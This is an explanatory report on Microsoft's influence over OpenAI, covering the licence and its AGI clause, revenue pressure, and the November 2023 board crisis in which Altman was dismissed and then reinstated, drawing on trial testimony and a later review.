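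In one partly known example, OpenAI approached Microsoft in the first half of 2023 about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product using OpenAI's publicly available service instead. Apple approached OpenAI that year about putting ChatGPT features on its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal.

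During the CMA's investigation, OpenAI at first said that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it, but by September 2024 it was stressing Microsoft's position in five critical inputs to its business. By then OpenAI was seeking looser terms, which gave it a reason to emphasize its dependence, but it also had an interest in its earlier denial. Microsoft itself acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

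The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The decision relied partly on changes announced that January, which let OpenAI buy some computing elsewhere. It is therefore weaker evidence about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft was still its only computing supplier.

### The license, and what happened at AGI

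When OpenAI (2019) announced the Microsoft deal in July 2019, it wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus." It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft had exclusive rights to the first model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. The nonprofit was itself a party to that agreement, nine months before it replaced "open source" with "distribute" in its certificate.

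The license grew with each investment. By 2023 it covered OpenAI's intellectual property generally. It was exclusive, except that OpenAI kept the same rights, so both companies could sell products based on the same models. Microsoft also got the right to place 20 engineers inside OpenAI over three years, according to trial testimony that Luciano-Adams reported.

OpenAI kept exclusive rights to AGI. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reported that the clause was intended to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI. The clause was probably the nonprofit's strongest contractual protection, since it let the board withhold the technology that the founders had worried about most.

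The protection depended on how the contract defined AGI. The Charter's definition leaves so much to judgment that a board could reasonably have declared AGI early and Microsoft could reasonably have disputed it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a more concrete test, first reported by The Information, in the companies' 2023 agreement. To count as AGI, systems had to outperform humans and be able to generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

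That figure was close to the combined limits of Microsoft ($92 billion) and the five early investors whose stakes came out at trial ($13.3 billion). So the test seems to have been whether OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. This protected Microsoft from losing its license before its investment could pay off, but it also made the exclusion much less useful as a safety measure. A system could be dangerous, or better than people at most work, long before it could earn $100 billion, and Microsoft would keep its rights until then.

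Accounts differ on whether the 2023 terms extended Microsoft's access to AGI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that they did. But the CMA still described AGI as excluded in March 2025, and when OpenAI announced new terms that October, it listed rights to models built after AGI among the changes. The exclusion therefore probably lasted until then, at least formally. The October terms also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI.

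In April 2026 the companies made OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026) and ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's license. The programmer Simon Willison took this to be the end of the AGI clause. His *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows the clause's wording from 2019 onward.

### Did Microsoft push OpenAI to make money?

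Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed in her deposition that Altman had told her the goal was important for continued funding from Microsoft. OpenAI expanded its sales effort and built up its business with large companies.

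This is good evidence of how Altman used Microsoft's expectations inside OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what Microsoft demanded, because Murati heard about the demand from him. The revenue goal may not have been a firm condition, since Microsoft invested the $10 billion even though OpenAI had projected less than a third of that revenue for 2022. By then, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had given Microsoft a better reason to invest.

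In mid-January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but was flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella replied. Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers OpenAI had. Altman answered that legal issues had delayed the launch, and that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people. The $20-a-month subscription went on sale on February 1.

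OpenAI was already planning the subscription, and its shortage of computing power gave it a practical reason to hurry, so Nadella did not have to force the decision. But Altman was asking his largest investor when to launch a product, less than four years after OpenAI had said that building one would mean changing its focus.

### The case for the deal

Nadella testified that he was proud Microsoft "took the risks when no one else was willing" to sponsor the lab. The funding figures support much of his claim. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that the hardware to build AGI might cost up to $10 billion, while donors and the five early investors together supplied less than $300 million. Microsoft's own refusals in 2017 and 2018 also suggest that it was hard to find anyone to pay for computing on this scale. Without a backer of Microsoft's size, OpenAI would probably have had to give up training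 the largest models, and the nonprofit would have controlled a much less important laboratory.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to accept every term. Google and Amazon had both supplied OpenAI with computing power before 2019, so Microsoft was not the only company that could. But neither is known to have offered $1 billion for a capped return, and OpenAI had little bargaining power before it had a successful product.

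Both companies also maintained that the deal left control with the nonprofit. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed directly for Microsoft's business customers. When the nonprofit's board decided to dismiss Altman that November, it did not consult Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement.

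## What did the November 2023 crisis show about the board's control?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to remove him, and Microsoft could not overrule it. But the board could not make OpenAI's employees stay under another chief executive, and Microsoft was ready to hire all of them.

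### Four votes out of six

The board shrank from eight members in 2019 to six by November 2023. Shivon Zilis left in 2023 after Musk launched a rival lab, xAI, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. The remaining directors were Altman, Brockman (the chairman), Sutskever and three independent directors without equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

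Sutskever and the three independent directors held four of the board's six seats, which gave them a majority, but on a board of eight they would have been one vote short. If the 2017 bylaws still applied, the four could remove Altman and Brockman from the board without a meeting and then, as the only directors left, dismiss Altman as CEO by unanimous written consent. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that they signed the dismissal on November 16.

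The independent directors had reason to think their majority might not last. Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least excluding him from some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. He also supported removing Toner, who in October 2023 had published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever also backed her removal at one point. If D'Angelo and Toner had both been removed, Altman and Brockman would have held two of the four remaining votes, enough to block a dismissal. This helps explain why the directors acted so quickly, but it also gives Altman's supporters grounds to suspect their motives.

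### The case against Altman, and his answers

In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's ability to do its job, but the board gave no examples. In her first long interview, which Fortune (2024) reported the following May, Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty, but much of the detail emerged only through *Musk v. Altman*.

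The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice and learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to GeekWire. McCauley called this "extremely concerning." Toner was less surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed." Altman replied that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

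The directors' case for dismissing Altman was that the missed email a year earlier fitted a pattern. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described "no one single cause" but a series of problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also accused him of manipulating the board's processes, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

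*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* gives two further examples. One is the deployment of GPT-4 in India, which the directors regarded as a warning sign. The other is an allegation that Altman misled a director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If he did, it was serious because OpenAI's directors chose one another, so he was interfering with the choice of his own supervisors.

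Much of the directors' evidence came from inside the company. Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. In an October 2025 deposition, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he thought Altman's dismissal was appropriate. He had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear."

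Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the memo's claims. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He also repeated her claim that Stripe, Brockman's previous employer, had essentially fired Brockman, without asking Brockman. The memo discussed GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, but Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through it. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

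Murati did have firsthand knowledge of how Altman treated her. She testified that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had complained in writing about his management as early as September 2022. But although she supplied much of the board's evidence, she described her concerns as "completely management related" and wanted him to remain chief executive.

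Altman denied at trial that he was dishonest. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, Piedmont Exedra reported. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little justification for it, according to Quartz (2026).

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. The findings gave something to each side:

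- The November 17 announcement accurately described the old board's decision and reasons.
- The decision resulted from a loss of trust in Altman, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.
- The directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

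Bret Taylor, the new chairman, added that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Taylor and Larry Summers, the former U.S. Treasury secretary, oversaw the review. Both had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so the investigation was not entirely independent of its outcome. Still, the finding that the original announcement was accurate is more credible because it did not favor Altman. Sutskever's testimony also supports the criticism of the process. He called it "rushed" and said the board was inexperienced.

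The finding on safety is harder to reconcile with the directors' testimony about GPT-4 in India. Most likely, the directors worried less about a particular product than about whether Altman was giving them reliable information, including about safety.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The board told Murati on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, at noon Pacific time, that he was being removed. The announcement went online immediately. The board also removed Brockman as a director but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Microsoft said publicly it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati's team.

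Nadella texted Altman with an idea on Saturday morning, and by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., where Altman and his colleagues could continue their work. Its papers would be ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion. That is nearly twice what it had agreed to invest in OpenAI, and about $32 million for each of the 770 employees.

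Other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was "definitely" not one of them.

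The directors also had a call with Anthropic about a possible merger. Sutskever said the other directors supported the idea more than he did, which Toner publicly denied, according to Marketing AI Institute. The talks quickly collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles." One obvious obstacle was that Microsoft could veto a merger.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied "directionally very bad."

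By the end of Monday, 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The total later passed 750, or about 97% of the staff. The signers wrote that the directors' process had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company." Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

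Tuesday's negotiations were about who would sit on the new board. Altman texted Nadella and Scott to ask about candidates. Nadella answered "No" to one candidate and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another, and neither candidate joined the board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was "too risky" because Summers would be deciding Altman's future. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

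That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. The following week it confirmed a non-voting observer's seat for Microsoft, which had given up its right to appoint a director earlier that year. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

Taylor testified that the outgoing directors "technically" appointed their successors, according to Luciano-Adams. They also won concessions in the negotiations: D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman lost theirs, and there would be an investigation. But Altman had helped choose the directors who would supervise him as chief executive, and had cleared the names with OpenAI's largest investor. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety."

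### Why the board gave way

Legally, the directors could have held out. After Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors still held a majority on the four-person board. Microsoft's veto did not cover the choice of chief executive, and investors had agreed that the mission came before their returns. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, although Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die."

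The board could not stop the staff from resigning, and OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers' knowledge. Normally, researchers who left would have lost their unvested equity and needed a new employer with enough computing power to continue their work. Microsoft could supply both the money and the computers, and it already had a license to OpenAI's technology.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, because it made the employees' threats much more credible. Letting OpenAI collapse might have served the mission if that had stopped dangerous work. But if the same people continued that work inside Microsoft, the nonprofit would lose control of it without making anyone safer. Nadella said he made the offer because he didn't want the staff to go to a competitor.

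Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing a sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal jeopardized the sale. Staff could cash in their equity only when OpenAI allowed it, so many stood to lose a rare chance to sell. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* argues that their protest "may have meant more" if they had not had an interest in that valuation. They would benefit financially if Altman returned, and by Tuesday Microsoft was promising the same compensation to anyone who moved, so staying at a shrinking OpenAI under Shear was the worst financial choice.

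Some of the 97% of staff who signed had reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman that they would resign. There was also some campaigning. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them of an "evil coup."

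The board's silence made this worse. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city." Even Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. They may have held back to protect their sources, since Murati and Sutskever still worked at OpenAI. According to Field, Toner complained that Murati would not tell her team how much her own account had influenced the decision. Toner also said that Murati was waiting to see which way things would go and didn't realize that she was the one determining it.

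Loyalty and money both gave employees reasons to side with Altman, and there is no good way to tell how much each contributed. The board could more easily have avoided another cause, its poor explanation for firing him. If it had given specific examples and had Murati's public support, it might have kept enough researchers to make Microsoft's offer less threatening.

### Were the directors right, weak or reckless?

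Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz defended the directors soon afterward, arguing that if the directors could no longer supervise Altman well enough to tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes, they were fulfilling their duties by acting. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, similarly testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from him.

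This argument is persuasive about the directors' right to act, which WilmerHale agreed they had, but less so about how they acted. Directors also owe their charity reasonable care, and they relied partly on secondhand claims that they could have checked. They could have demanded better reporting from Altman or commissioned an inquiry before dismissing him, although an inquiry would have given him time to organize against them.

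Other scholars thought the outcome was nearly unavoidable. Roberto Tallarita, writing in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023, argued that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much cash. An unsigned *Harvard Law Review* note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), described employees paid in equity as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission. It concluded that a drift toward profit may be "inevitable."

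The employees' letter and Microsoft's offer fit this account well, but the dismissal does not, because the directors completely ignored the investors' interests and held out for four days. The three independent directors had no equity, and Toner cited the mission when she explained why they gave way. The profit motive could affect the outcome without corrupting the directors, because it influenced people they needed and could not replace.

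Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, make nearly the opposite criticism. They worry that directors who answer to nobody may do too much. They compare OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, on the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. After a costly fight, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They argue that OpenAI's board did the same, because Altman stayed while Sutskever, Murati and other safety-minded researchers eventually left.

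The danger to investors mostly passed. The employee share sale was going ahead again within weeks, and by late December OpenAI was discussing new funding at a valuation of $100 billion or more. Damage to the mission is more plausible. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety, and that OpenAI later broke up two teams working on long-term risks. But it is hard to show that the failed dismissal caused these changes. Murati is also an odd example of a safety-minded person OpenAI lost, since she called her complaints managerial and was the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return.

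Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had motives other than safety. They doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused such a crisis. They are probably right, since such a board would be unlikely to surprise Microsoft. They point to Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the people responsible for protecting the mission. A similar rule at OpenAI would have given investors formal power over the directors, and Microsoft was by far the largest investor. The company would have been more stable, but the nonprofit's control would have depended on the investors it was supposed to restrain.

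The consumer group Public Citizen (2024) thought OpenAI's for-profit business might now control the nonprofit, and on January 9, 2024, it asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. If the business did have control, the group wanted him to seek the nonprofit's dissolution and have the full value of its assets, including its control of the business, used to endow other charities. The group cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer whose conversion put more than $3.2 billion into health foundations.

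Public Citizen relied on press reports and acknowledged that OpenAI's structure was unclear. Texts that became public two years later, in which Microsoft executives rejected candidates for the board, would have strengthened its case. But those texts are about how the new directors were chosen. To show that the charity had abandoned its purpose, Bonta would also have needed evidence of what the directors did once in office, and they had served for only seven weeks when Public Citizen wrote to him.
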